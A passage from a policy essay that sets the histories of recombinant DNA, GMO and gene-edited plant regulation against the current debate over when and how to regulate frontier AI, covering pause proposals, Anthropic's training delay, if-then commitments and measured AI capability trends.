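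But regulators using a product-based trigger still have to say which features of the product matter. With StarLink maize, the EPA knew what to look for because scientists had already studied food allergens. It could not have listed the warning signs of a harm that nobody had seen before, and unfamiliar harms are the main reason for regulating a new technology early. A product-based trigger therefore still rests on an assumption about where the risk lies, but places it in the trait instead of the method. Lawmakers may also end up with another arbitrary number, as the EU did in 2026 when it limited the number of changes an edited plant could have and still be exempt from the GMO rules. The compute thresholds in frontier AI rules are similar. Lawmakers count operations because they cannot directly count dangerous capabilities.

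Product-based triggers are probably better for harms that regulators already understand, while process-based triggers are probably better for the first years of a method that nobody understands. Either kind will cover some harmless things and miss some dangerous ones. How much it hurts to cover harmless things depends on what officials then require. French companies that had to register carbon black each year lost much less than a breeder who could not sell an edited plant.

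## Whether early rules could be changed

A badly targeted rule does limited damage if officials can fix it soon after they find the mistake. The NIH took about two years to correct its recombinant DNA rules once its director saw they needed revision. The EU will have taken ten years to change how its GMO law treats gene-edited plants. American officials comprehensively revised their plant rules after 33 years, and a court then struck down the revision.

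### Why the first NIH revision took so long

The NIH had expected to revise its 1976 Guidelines often but had not said how. Fredrickson adds that NIH staff lacked the power to interpret the rules or make minor changes, so a researcher who wanted to alter an existing project needed the NIH's approval first. Biologists were partly responsible for this, because they had asked for decisions to come from the NIH to avoid having committees at their own universities questioning their experiments.

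The RAC began redrafting the rules in January 1977 and presented a complete rewrite that September. Approval took another 15 months. After a two-day hearing in December, the NIH called further meetings of specialists on viruses and plant diseases, because critics had challenged some of the containment levels. The draft then went to the NIH's parent department, where health secretary Joseph Califano's staff took a close interest in the legal questions. Meanwhile, some environmental groups campaigned for more procedural safeguards.

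In July 1978 the NIH published a new version of the Guidelines with its reasons, which filled 136 pages. According to Talbot, it mailed this version to more than 2,500 people and received 170 replies. The department's chief lawyer, Peter Libassi, held another hearing in September, and the NIH issued the revised Guidelines on 22 December.

Fredrickson resented much of this, but he acknowledged that Libassi's detailed analysis had added only a few weeks. After it, even the fiercest critics could not complain that nobody had consulted the public. Most of the delay probably came from having to revise everything at once with no agreed procedure.

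### The procedure of December 1978

The revised Guidelines lowered containment for most experiments and exempted some altogether. They also set out how to change the rules in future:

1. Anyone may send the NIH a proposed change.
2. The NIH publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a regular RAC meeting, and invites comments.
3. The RAC discusses the proposal and the comments at an open meeting, where members of the public may speak, and votes on a recommendation.
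4. The NIH director makes the final decision and publishes it. (In June 1981 this job passed to the head of one of the NIH's institutes.)

Officials could now change one rule without reopening all the others, so scientists got changes faster. The department also gave outsiders a larger say in those changes. It enlarged the RAC to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the university.

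Talbot lists 13 published notices of changes between April 1979 and August 1982. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes the most important changes. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies. Many researchers using it could now notify their local committee instead of sending the NIH details of their work. In July 1981, after representatives of these committees wrote to the RAC, the NIH exempted research with K-12 from the Guidelines.

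That exemption came four years after the Falmouth workshop, where specialists had agreed that K-12 could not cause an epidemic. The delay looks overcautious in hindsight, but relaxing the rules in stages let officials check that each change had caused no trouble before making the next.

Some scientists wanted to loosen the rules much further. In April 1981 the RAC considered a proposal from David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and the biologist Allan Campbell to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, and in December the NIH published two texts for comment. The RAC had adapted the first from a compromise by Baltimore, and it replaced the bans on certain experiments with warnings. The second, by the working group's chair, Susan Gottesman, kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of some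 experiments. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for Gottesman's version, which the NIH adopted in April.

The vote is good evidence that the procedure was more than a way of dismantling the rules. The committee included many scientists, and nobody had yet found an actual hazard, but the committee still chose not to recommend making the rules voluntary.

### The end of the RAC and the plan to replace the Guidelines

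Fredrickson noted that officials could use the new procedure to abolish the Guidelines once nobody needed them. Officials never did, and the Guidelines outlasted the RAC, the committee that wrote them. The RAC later reviewed trials that put genes into human patients, which the FDA also regulated. In 2014 the Institute of Medicine advised limiting the RAC's reviews to exceptional trials, and very few qualified. NIH's *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018) proposed ending these reviews, removing the RAC from the Guidelines and turning it into a committee on emerging biotechnologies. NIH made these changes in 2019.

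The NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines. It announced an overhaul of its biosafety rules in September 2025 (NIH 2025), then released a draft on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October (NIH, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*).

The most important change is to what brings research under the Guidelines. The current Guidelines apply to researchers at NIH-supported institutions who use recombinant or synthetic genetic material. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of the two texts, the draft would also cover work with unmodified germs that cause human disease, with toxins, and with prions, the misfolded proteins behind some brain diseases. It would drop genetically modified plants. It would still cover other research involving genetic modification, but only if that research poses a known or potential risk to human health.

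The NIH took 50 years to propose basing its rules mostly on hazard instead of technique, even though it had one of the most flexible revision procedures in the three histories. The procedure worked well for adjusting containment levels, which scientists kept asking to change, but it didn't make anyone reconsider whether recombinant DNA was the right thing to regulate.

### The British comparison

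Britain had less to revise because its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group built up its rules case by case. A body that works this way can use what it learns from one application in judging the next, without having to publish 136 pages and hold two hearings.

But researchers find it harder to know in advance what a body that decides case by case will require, and they depend on it to answer quickly. Fredrickson considered delays inevitable when the NIH made so many decisions centrally, and British scientists also had to go through a central body. He did not say that Britain relaxed its rules any sooner. The comparison suggests only that case-by-case rules are less likely to become hard to change, as the American ones did.

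### How the EU changed its GMO law

Nobody could amend the EU's list of exempt techniques by publishing a notice and holding a meeting. After the Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 that gene-edited plants came under the 2001 directive, only new legislation could take them out again. The European Commission's record of the process shows where the time went:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Court ruling | July 2018 |
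| National governments ask the Commission for a study | November 2019 |
| The Commission publishes the study | April 2021 |
| The Commission proposes a new law | July 2023 |
| Parliament and governments adopt it | June 2026 |
| The law enters into force | July 2026 |
| The new rules start to apply | July 2028 |

In its 2021 study the Commission concluded that the GMO law was not fit for regulating plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis inserts DNA from the same species or one that breeders can cross with it. The Commission found that the approval procedure could be disproportionate for such plants, given the evidence already available on their safety. The Commission then took more than two years to propose a law, and Parliament and governments took almost three more to agree on one.

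The plants remain under the old rules until July 2028, partly because officials still have more rules to write. According to its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the European Commission expects to adopt the detailed requirements for applicants early in 2028, and Parliament or the Council could still object to some of them.

The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026), divides plants made by these two techniques into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must stay within several limits:

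- A targeted change may replace or insert up to 20 letters of DNA, though it may delete any number.
- A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain no more than three such changes.
- DNA inserted from a related plant may not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists among plants that breeders can cross.
- The plant may have no more than 20 changes in total for each set of chromosomes it carries. Wheat has six sets, so the limit for wheat is 120.

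A plant designed to tolerate weedkillers or to make a known insecticide cannot be in category 1, however small the change to its DNA. Lawmakers reasoned that spraying practices can harm the environment whatever technique was used to breed the crop. British ecologists had found something similar in the farm-scale trials. The EU has added a product-based test to a law still based largely on process.

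Companies must apply for category 1 status. If they want to run a field trial, the national authority has 30 working days to check the plant against the criteria. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object. If anyone objects, the Commission decides after consulting the European Food Safety Authority, and national representatives can advise on the decision but not block it. This is a large change from the older procedure, in which objections led to votes that often ended without a decision. Once a plant has category 1 status, the EU's GMO rules no longer apply to it, but its seed must still carry a label and organic farmers may not use it.

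All other plants made by the two techniques go into category 2 and stay under GMO law, with some adjustments. Officials can tailor the risk assessment to the plant and may waive environmental monitoring. Approvals normally become permanent when a company first renews them. Governments can still ban cultivation on their own territory. Most of the 2001 law is unchanged, and it still applies in full to genetically modified animals and microbes, and to plants containing genes from species they could not cross with.

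### What opponents of the regulation object to

Davies (2026) reports in *EU passes gene editing regulation* that seed and biotechnology companies called the law a breakthrough. Its opponents included Greens, Social Democrats and the Left in the European Parliament. Meunier (2026) sets out their case in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, written for the French publication Inf'OGM. Companies can sell category 1 plants without a risk assessment, a label on the food or a published method for detecting them, and governments cannot ban farmers from growing them. Meunier concludes that nobody will be able to monitor the plants' effects on health or the environment after release.

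Opponents also fear that a few large companies will control the new plants through patents, and that farmers will face legal claims when patented genes turn up in their fields by accident. Lawmakers responded with a code of conduct and an expert group, neither of which can compel a company to share a patent. In 2024 Parliament demanded food labels, risk assessments and limits on patents. After an election changed its membership, it voted down amendments to restore these demands. The amendments needed a majority of all 720 members, and Meunier reports that some failed very narrowly.

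The objection about monitoring seems the most serious. If an edited plant caused an unexpected allergy, investigators could not use food labels to find out who had eaten it. Supporters can reply that the same is true of conventionally bred plants, whose risks lawmakers considered comparable. The strength of that reply depends on how sound the criteria for equivalence are, and they limit how much DNA a developer changes, mostly without regard to what the changes do.

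To get category 1 status for a plant, companies must submit DNA data for officials to check, so Meunier exaggerates in writing that they need only declare that they qualify. But the officials check only whether the plant fits the criteria, and do not assess its safety.

### The American plant rule that a court struck down

The US Department of Agriculture could revise its plant rules without going to Congress, yet it took even longer than the EU. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) wrote the rules in 1987, and they applied mainly to engineered plants containing DNA from a plant pest. The law firm article *USDA Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service Modernizes Its Approach* traces the effort to replace them back to George W. Bush's presidency and describes three proposals before APHIS finished in May 2020.

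APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)* describes the rule as the first comprehensive revision of the agency's biotechnology regulations since 1987, with a focus on a plant's properties instead of how it was made. APHIS exempted certain plants that breeders could have developed conventionally. For others, it introduced a quicker review of whether the plant was likely to become a pest. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) reports that certain reviews took about 41 days on average.

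The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and edited plants would escape oversight under the rule. A trade association for grain and feed companies also thought the rule exempted too many plants, and feared that it would disrupt exports to countries with stricter laws.

On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down. The National Law Review reports that the court faulted APHIS for not analysing conflicting scientific evidence on its exemption for plants that breeders could have produced conventionally. The court did not order a return to the old rules for plants already exempted, of which there were at least 99. It did not find any of them dangerous.

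APHIS went back to its earlier procedures, and in June 2025 it restored the old text to the federal code (APHIS, 2025). Developers of regulated plants must again petition for each new plant they want to free from the rules. In October 2026, APHIS announced that it had freed one such plant, an African marigold engineered to have red flowers (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers*).

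The department has meanwhile written a replacement, which reached the White House for review in June, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). Among other things, the department planned to exempt products it had already reviewed, as well as plants and microbes that the EPA regulates.

### Why some corrections took longer than others

The table compares these cases with the American chemicals law that governed most nanomaterials. The dates when officials recognised a problem are approximate, and opponents of the new EU law would deny that the old one was mistaken.

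| Rule | Problem recognised | Corrected | Instrument | Who could block a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH containment rules of 1976 | By the end of 1976 | December 1978 | Conditions on research grants, with no revision procedure | The NIH director or the health secretary |
| NIH rules for *E. coli* K-12 | 1977 | Relaxed in 1980, ended in 1981 | Conditions on research grants, with a revision procedure from 1978 | The NIH director |
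| US plant rules of 1987 | About 2005 | 2020, but struck down in 2024 | Agency regulation | The department, the White House or a court |
| EU GMO law, for edited plants | 2021 | Adopted in 2026, applies from 2028 | EU legislation | The Commission, Parliament or enough national governments |
| US chemicals law of 1976 | 1991 | 2016 | Act of Congress | Either chamber of Congress or the president |

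Legal form explains some of the pattern. The two rules that needed new legislation took a long time to correct, while the NIH could change the conditions on its own grants. Less formal rules are easier to change, but officials were still slow to revise two of them. They spent about 15 years revising the American plant rules, which were only an agency regulation. The Commission's definition of a nanomaterial was a recommendation that the Commission could change by itself, but it finished its review seven and a half years late.

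The NIH's experience is the best evidence for a written revision procedure, because the same agency had the same kind of rule before and after 1978. It made almost no changes in the first 30 months and then published 13 notices in less than four years. The comparison is imperfect because the evidence and the RAC's membership also changed. Having a procedure is also not enough by itself. APHIS had to publish its proposals and consider comments, but nothing required it to reach a decision, whereas the RAC met regularly and anyone could put a proposal on its agenda.

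Regulators needed new evidence to change the rules, but its arrival rarely determined when they changed them. The NIH had the main findings from the Falmouth workshop 18 months before it issued its first revision. The criteria in the EU's new law draw partly on an assessment of cisgenic plants that the European Food Safety Authority published in 2012, 14 years before lawmakers acted on it. The plant rule shows that when regulators change a rule without dealing properly with the evidence, opponents can persuade a court to undo the change.

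Public trust is harder to test. After outsiders joined the RAC, opposition to relaxing the Guidelines seems to have faded. Johnson records only one major bill on recombinant DNA in the 1979–1980 Congress, and no action on it. The extra hearings of 1978 may have saved time later. However, the EU consulted the public repeatedly on its GMO laws without winning much trust. People may have worried less about bacteria in a laboratory than about food, regardless of how the rules were made.

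Organised interests probably account for most of the remaining difference. Almost everyone the NIH regulated wanted looser rules, and after 1978 few organised groups worked to keep them strict. In Europe, seed companies wanted change, but organic growers, small farmers' groups and environmental parties had built markets or campaigns around keeping GMOs out. Lawmakers passed the regulation partly by making concessions to these groups, such as the ban on category 1 plants in organic farming. The European law was 20 years old and had many defenders by the time officials concluded that it was wrong for edited plants, whereas the NIH loosened its rules when they were two years old.

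### Whether easy revision could tighten rules

Most of these changes loosened rules. Talbot's summary of the Guidelines in 1983 lists more exemptions, lower containment and fewer prior approvals than in 1978. One would expect this if the first rules were too strict, but a regulator choosing a flexible rule also needs to know whether it could tighten the rule if a danger turned up.

A few recent changes are encouraging. In April 2024, the NIH added containment requirements for organisms with gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows (NIH, 2024). It had outlined the requirements only eight months earlier. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) bulletin reports that the NIH tightened the rules again in 2025 by telling institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees. The 2026 draft policy would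 extend the rules to natural disease agents, but it would also let local committees relax containment for moderately dangerous ones without asking the NIH.

The Department of Agriculture also tightened its plant rules far faster than it loosened them. Until August 2003, a developer could grow crops engineered to make industrial chemicals after a quick notification. The department then required permits under an interim rule that took effect before officials had finished considering comments. APHIS's *Introductions of Plants Genetically Engineered To Produce Industrial Compounds* (2005) made the rule final without changing it.

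These changes mostly affected small or new groups, though. APHIS described the industrial crops as a "small subgroup" of engineered plants, and few laboratories work with gene drives. Tightening a rule on something that many companies already sell is likely to be much harder. The EU did ban titanium dioxide in food within about a year of its safety authority's warning, but manufacturers could easily do without a white pigment. None of the three histories includes a case in which regulators had to withdraw a widely used and valuable product after discovering a serious danger in it.

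Permissions can also outlast the rule that created them. When the American court struck down the 2020 plant rule, plants that APHIS had already exempted kept their exemptions. This was fair to developers who had relied on those decisions, but it means officials who loosen a rule by mistake may be able to correct the mistake only for new products.

The new EU law is easier to revise than the old one, but not equally easy to loosen and to tighten. The Commission can change the numerical limits for category 1 if it publishes scientific evidence that they no longer match what happens in nature or conventional breeding. Parliament or the Council then has two months to object, or four if either asks for more time. The Commission has no such power over the list of excluded traits. If an edited trait that met the limits proved harmful, officials could use emergency powers in food and seed law against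 particular products, but adding the trait to the list would take new legislation. The Commission must report on how the law is working three to seven years after the first decision on a plant, and fully evaluate the law two to three years after that. Since applications cannot begin before July 2028, the evaluation is unlikely before 2033.

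## The debate over when to regulate AI and how far the comparison holds

Most people in the debate over AI would find the EU's timetable for gene-edited plants very slow. They argue over months or a few years, because many of them expect AI to change enormously in that time. Some want developers to stop, and some want binding rules now. Others would rely on existing law, or have developers promise in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

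### Calls for a pause

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to write shared safety protocols. They pointed out that society had already paused other technologies, such as human cloning, but no major laboratory stopped training.

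Blue and Hogan observe that the Future of Life Institute borrowed the Asilomar model but changed its timing. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments came before the Asilomar conference and gave scientists time to meet. The Institute held its own conference at Asilomar in 2017, published principles, and asked for a pause six years later, when AI companies were already selling the technology.

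In October 2025 the Institute organised a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. The proposal is closer to a ban than to the 1974 moratorium, because it sets no date for a decision and names nobody to judge whether the conditions have been met. The European halt on GM crops lasted for years partly because no government had to say when it would end.

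Other advocates have made more specific proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while still letting people use today's safe applications. Much of the proposal is about verification because the two governments don't trust each other. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for a grim 2025 forecast, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

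Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the 2023 proposal came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

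That is the option value argument, that waiting is worth something only if people learn from it. But Amodei doesn't consider other uses of the time. Between July 1974 and February 1975, biologists learned very little about the hazards of recombinant DNA, but they worked out how to contain it. AI companies and governments could have done something similar in 2023.

### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei now wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous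 amount of data.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's reasons for the delay. The company wanted to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better and to improve the model's alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). No security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

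Two groups estimated how much time these measures would buy, both using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The figures come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
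| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The delays are short because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic continued its other work when it postponed pretraining, and a company that is not yet allowed to use its newest model can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a little too low, and all of these estimates are very uncertain.

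Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is talking about how much of its lead Anthropic gave up, while Lifland is talking about how much later the danger arrives, so both could be right. Anthropic was trying to get a better protected and better behaved model, and neither figure measures that. If the company uses the six weeks well, the delay could be worth much more than three days.

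Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would have American companies resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

Many AI company employees want something in between. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need "the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It is probably the closest modern counterpart to the Berg letter, since the people building the technology signed it. Berg and his colleagues could carry out their own request, whereas the employees asked the US government to support an international effort because each company is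 under pressure not to slow down alone.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave the timing problem its current name, the "evidence dilemma". Its 2026 edition explains that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks and the effectiveness of safeguards emerges slowly. If officials act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

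Developers may replace an AI model before anyone has understood it. This is a harsher version of the Collingridge dilemma, because Collingridge assumed that people would eventually understand a technology, though too late to change it easily. The report leaves governments to decide how to respond.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that requiring a high standard of proof before any regulation is itself a policy choice that favours inaction. They cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades asking for more evidence. They also point out that the evidence on AI is skewed, because companies hold much of it and familiar, easily measured harms get more study than unprecedented ones. They conclude that the first rules should produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to register models, report incidents and let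 outsiders examine their systems.

The tobacco comparison assumes that the danger is real and the industry is hiding it. But people who asked for more evidence about recombinant DNA in the 1970s turned out to be largely right. Rules that produce evidence are still useful whether or not the danger is real. American regulators spent years knowing very little about nanomaterials, which is a strong argument for such rules.

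Another reason for waiting is the fear that regulation would make a country lose the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it. Abiri argues that a country that deregulates will not keep its lead for long, because AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Second, regulation does not always slow innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. Third, a race without safeguards gives every country's enemies better tools for cyberattacks, propaganda and biological weapons.

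Abiri supports the second point with the example of the car industry, arguing that environmental standards helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. Even if they did, governments set those standards for a mature technology whose pollution they could measure. The European GMO directives are a closer precedent for an early rule, and European farmers still grow very few GM crops.

### Relying on existing law and learning from experience

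Those who favor restraint also cite precedents. Susan Dudley's paper *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* uses commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet to examine how far existing law can address AI. An American Enterprise Institute essay compares early AI rules to the red flag laws, which required someone to walk ahead of early motor vehicles carrying a red flag. It warns that regulating today's general-purpose models as if they were older, simpler AI would sacrifice benefits and might target the wrong harms. The essay recommends "learning through experiences of the new and not past fears of the old".

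Bronwyn Howell made the related point in an interview with AEI that unpredicted developments can be good as well as bad, and that constraints imposed too soon also stop the good ones. The Hill's *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI* describes how alarm over cloning in the 1990s faded as biotechnology became more useful and familiar.

Golden Rice gives some support to Howell's argument, though regulators caused only part of that delay. Cloning is a poor example of regulatory restraint, because many countries banned human reproductive cloning soon after Dolly, and the bans may be part of the reason for the later calm. Learning from experience also requires that someone collect evidence of what happens and that the first serious mistake be small enough to survive.

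Existing law also includes liability, which lets people sue a company that harms them through carelessness. Amodei wants to keep it but doubts that it is enough without new regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that liability does not give companies the right incentives. A company cannot pay for damage larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

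Demanding too much too soon may also backfire politically. Amodei (2026) argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some people called for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it, which made a backlash inevitable. If he is right, an early campaign can make it harder to get rules once the evidence arrives.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) reject the choice between alarm and complacency in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, but expect the pace of its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They still want serious reform of institutions and much more work on resilience, the ability of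 society to withstand attacks and accidents, which they consider the most neglected defence.

Their argument is convincing for harms that depend on adoption, such as job losses, since a company may take years to reorganise around a new tool. It is weaker for harms that don't, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent. Resilience would still help against such an attack, because a well-protected computer system is harder to break into whichever model attacks it. A government can therefore invest in resilience without first guessing which models will be dangerous, a guess it would have to make when choosing a trigger for a rule.

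### If-then commitments

Another group would settle the timing question by agreeing on the response before the danger appears. Holden Karnofsky details the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment. If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, its developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model until they are. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to stop users from getting that help. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in 2023.

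The promise is attractive because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on it. Someone who thinks models will never help a novice build such a weapon loses little by accepting it. The NIH used similar reasoning in 1976, when it let researchers use less containment once they had shown that a piece of DNA was pure and apparently harmless.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group of academics, is mostly about how to find out whether the condition for regulating has been met. It argues that officials need not wait to see a harm before acting, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would be destructive without watching one explode. Drawing on the histories of tobacco, energy and the internet, it recommends more disclosure by companies, outside assessments, incident reporting, and thresholds that officials can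 update.

Companies have found if-then commitments easier to write than to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while competitors went ahead. Nine months later it delayed a model because its alignment and security did not meet a new, higher standard. The delay is some evidence that such conditions can change what a company does, but Anthropic both set the standard and decided when it had been met.

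Other conditions are too vague to bind anyone. In a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepts that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, but the statement gives no figure for how much acceleration that would take.

Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects constant arguments over individual models, because the science of assessing their risks is so poor. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap is easier to check but, like the EU's size limit for nanomaterials, is only indirectly related to the danger.

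### How closely the technologies match

Frontier AI resembles recombinant DNA research in 1974 in that many of the people warning about it are also building it, experts disagree widely about the danger, and developers wrote most of the first rules. The differences are useful too. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that a comparison can help by showing why a policy that worked before would fail now.

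Vermeer compared four older technologies on features that affect how governments can control them:

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, at the time of Asilomar |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that can be controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

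Vermeer matched genetic engineering to AI that is risky but accessible, and thought nuclear governance might suit AI that is risky, expensive and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor. A frontier model can belong to both groups at different times. Training it requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. Once its weights have been published or stolen, many more people can use it. The lessons from genetic engineering therefore apply better after a model has spread than while a company is building it.

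### Speed

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

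The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. At the current rate, an error that large would shift the date at which models reached a given horizon by only about four months.

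After 1978, the NIH changed its Guidelines about every three months, the fastest sustained pace of revision in the three histories. If a regulator revised AI rules at that pace, METR's time horizons would grow nearly 1.8-fold between revisions on the current trend. The NIH's first revision took 30 months, and if the trend lasted that long, horizons would grow more than 300-fold. A model with a horizon 300 times as long isn't necessarily 300 times as dangerous, and Kapoor and colleagues would add that society changes far more slowly than METR's figures. But a rule about what models can do still has to be revised often enough to keep up with their capabilities.

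AI is also speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research.

AI's rapid development weakens the lesson from the NIH that regulators can start strict and relax the rules as evidence builds up. That approach worked because biologists kept using *E. coli* K-12, so old studies of the strain still applied, whereas a safety test of one AI model may be of little use in judging the next. Rapid development also makes a written revision procedure that outsiders can start more important. The EU's trouble with "mutagenesis" becomes more relevant too, since a regulatory trigger that took about 15 years to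 go out of date for plants might take one or two for AI.

### Private funding

The NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA rules by threatening to withhold grants. No public body has that power over frontier AI companies, which private investors fund. Anthropic, for example, went public less than two weeks before Amodei announced the training delay.

Biologists had already noticed the problem in their own field. Blue and Hogan describe a meeting in 2000 at which many of the original Asilomar organisers decided that their model could no longer work, partly because commercial interests in genetics had created conflicts that undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

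Reputation still has some influence on AI companies. Amodei says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that rivals then become more interested in those practices. The Berg letter, signed by eminent scientists, put similar pressure on biologists in 1974. But a biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained little more than credit for being first, while a leading AI company may gain billions by moving first.

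Private funding makes the history of nanomaterials more relevant, because companies again hold the evidence that regulators need. Anthropic gave outside researchers a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), far more than most nanomaterial makers offered anyone. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them. Regulators do have an advantage they lacked with nanomaterials, because they already know who the main developers are.

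### Copyable software

One NIH safeguard was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equivalent, because a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original. A large model needs expensive hardware to run, but a thief with enough money can rent or buy that hardware.

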